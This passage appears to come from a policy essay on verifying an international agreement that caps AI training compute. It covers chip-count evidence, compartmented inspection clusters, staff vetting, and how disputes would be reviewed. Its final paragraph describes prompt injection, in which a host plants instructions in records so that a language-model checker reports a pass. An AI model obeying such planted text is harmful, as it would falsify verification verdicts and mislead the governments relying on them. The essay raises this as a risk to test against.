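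Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but accept the risk because they think a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction. If they are right about the stakes, neither government would rely on another body's word, so an inspectorate that filtered its findings might not satisfy either.

The draft agreement's thresholds also limit what the two governments could learn. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and $2.30 a chip-hour, the largest permitted run would cost about $640,000, so inspectors would not see a frontier model being trained. Leaks could still damage the agreement, because inspectors could carry a more efficient training method from an approved run in one country to the other. The draft restricts research partly to keep such methods from undermining the threshold.

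An agreement could use the two approaches for different types of information. Both governments could receive full evidence on the number and location of chips, because this evidence reveals little about methods and each government will want to check it for itself. Code, settings and data would stay in compartments, and governments would receive only verdicts on them. Defence ministries would probably object to sharing chip counts.

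### Objections and replies

Three decades of work on warhead inspection did not produce an electronic device of any complexity that both sides trusted. Cankaya answers that each side can use a device it trusts and compare the outputs, but this works only if the devices do not share a weakness. The third cluster may share one, because few countries could supply a cluster that did not depend on American or Chinese components. Each rival might also suspect that the third party favoured the other. The parties would also have to agree on who installs the equipment, who supplies its power and which machine feeds data into all three clusters, which the working draft leaves open.

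Cankaya adds that neither side can risk being caught. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must beat every layer of defence each time, so random checks deter cheating even if no single layer is perfect. This argument is convincing for a host hiding a training run, which must escape detection for months. It is weaker for an inspector stealing weights, because a single theft cannot be undone. A government might decide that a complete copy of a rival's best model was worth losing the agreement. The host's protection should therefore rest on physical limits, such as a slow connection out of the room, and not on the inspector's fear of exposure.

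*Staff may be loyal to their own governments.* The Banbury centre relied on British vetting alone. New recruits worked under escort for about six months while officials checked them, and in 2018 one failed and had to leave. Huawei accepted this, but China would be unlikely to accept British or American vetting for inspectors in its laboratories. The usual alternative is to mix nationalities so that staff watch each other, as Brazil and Argentina do in their joint nuclear agency. Cankaya suggests the same for guards and inspection teams, and would automate as much of the work as possible. Fewer people would then see anything worth stealing, but the trustworthiness of those who maintain the equipment would matter more.

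*Some disputes will need human review.* A pass-or-fail system works as long as every check passes. When the clusters disagree or a re-run gives the wrong answer, somebody has to find out whether the cause was a bug or a violation. The working draft leaves that procedure to later negotiation. The number of disputes depends on the rate of false alarms. If the room runs 10,000 checks a day and one in 100,000 fails by accident, people will have to examine about 36 cases a year, each of which might contain a customer's conversation or part of a training program. At one in a million, there would be about four.

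The parties could also delay human inspection of the record. They could first repeat the check on replacement machines in the room, and then the host could offer an explanation for the clusters to test. If doubt remained, a small panel from countries outside the dispute could read the record in the room without taking copies, much as American audit inspectors did with some Chinese papers in Hong Kong. Panel members would remember what they read, so the host would want them to see only the disputed fragment.

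A language model could make some of these judgements instead, and checking rules about how people use an AI model will often require interpreting text. But the host supplies that text and could plant instructions in its records telling the software to report a pass, a trick known as prompt injection. An inspector would have to test the software against such tricks before relying on it.
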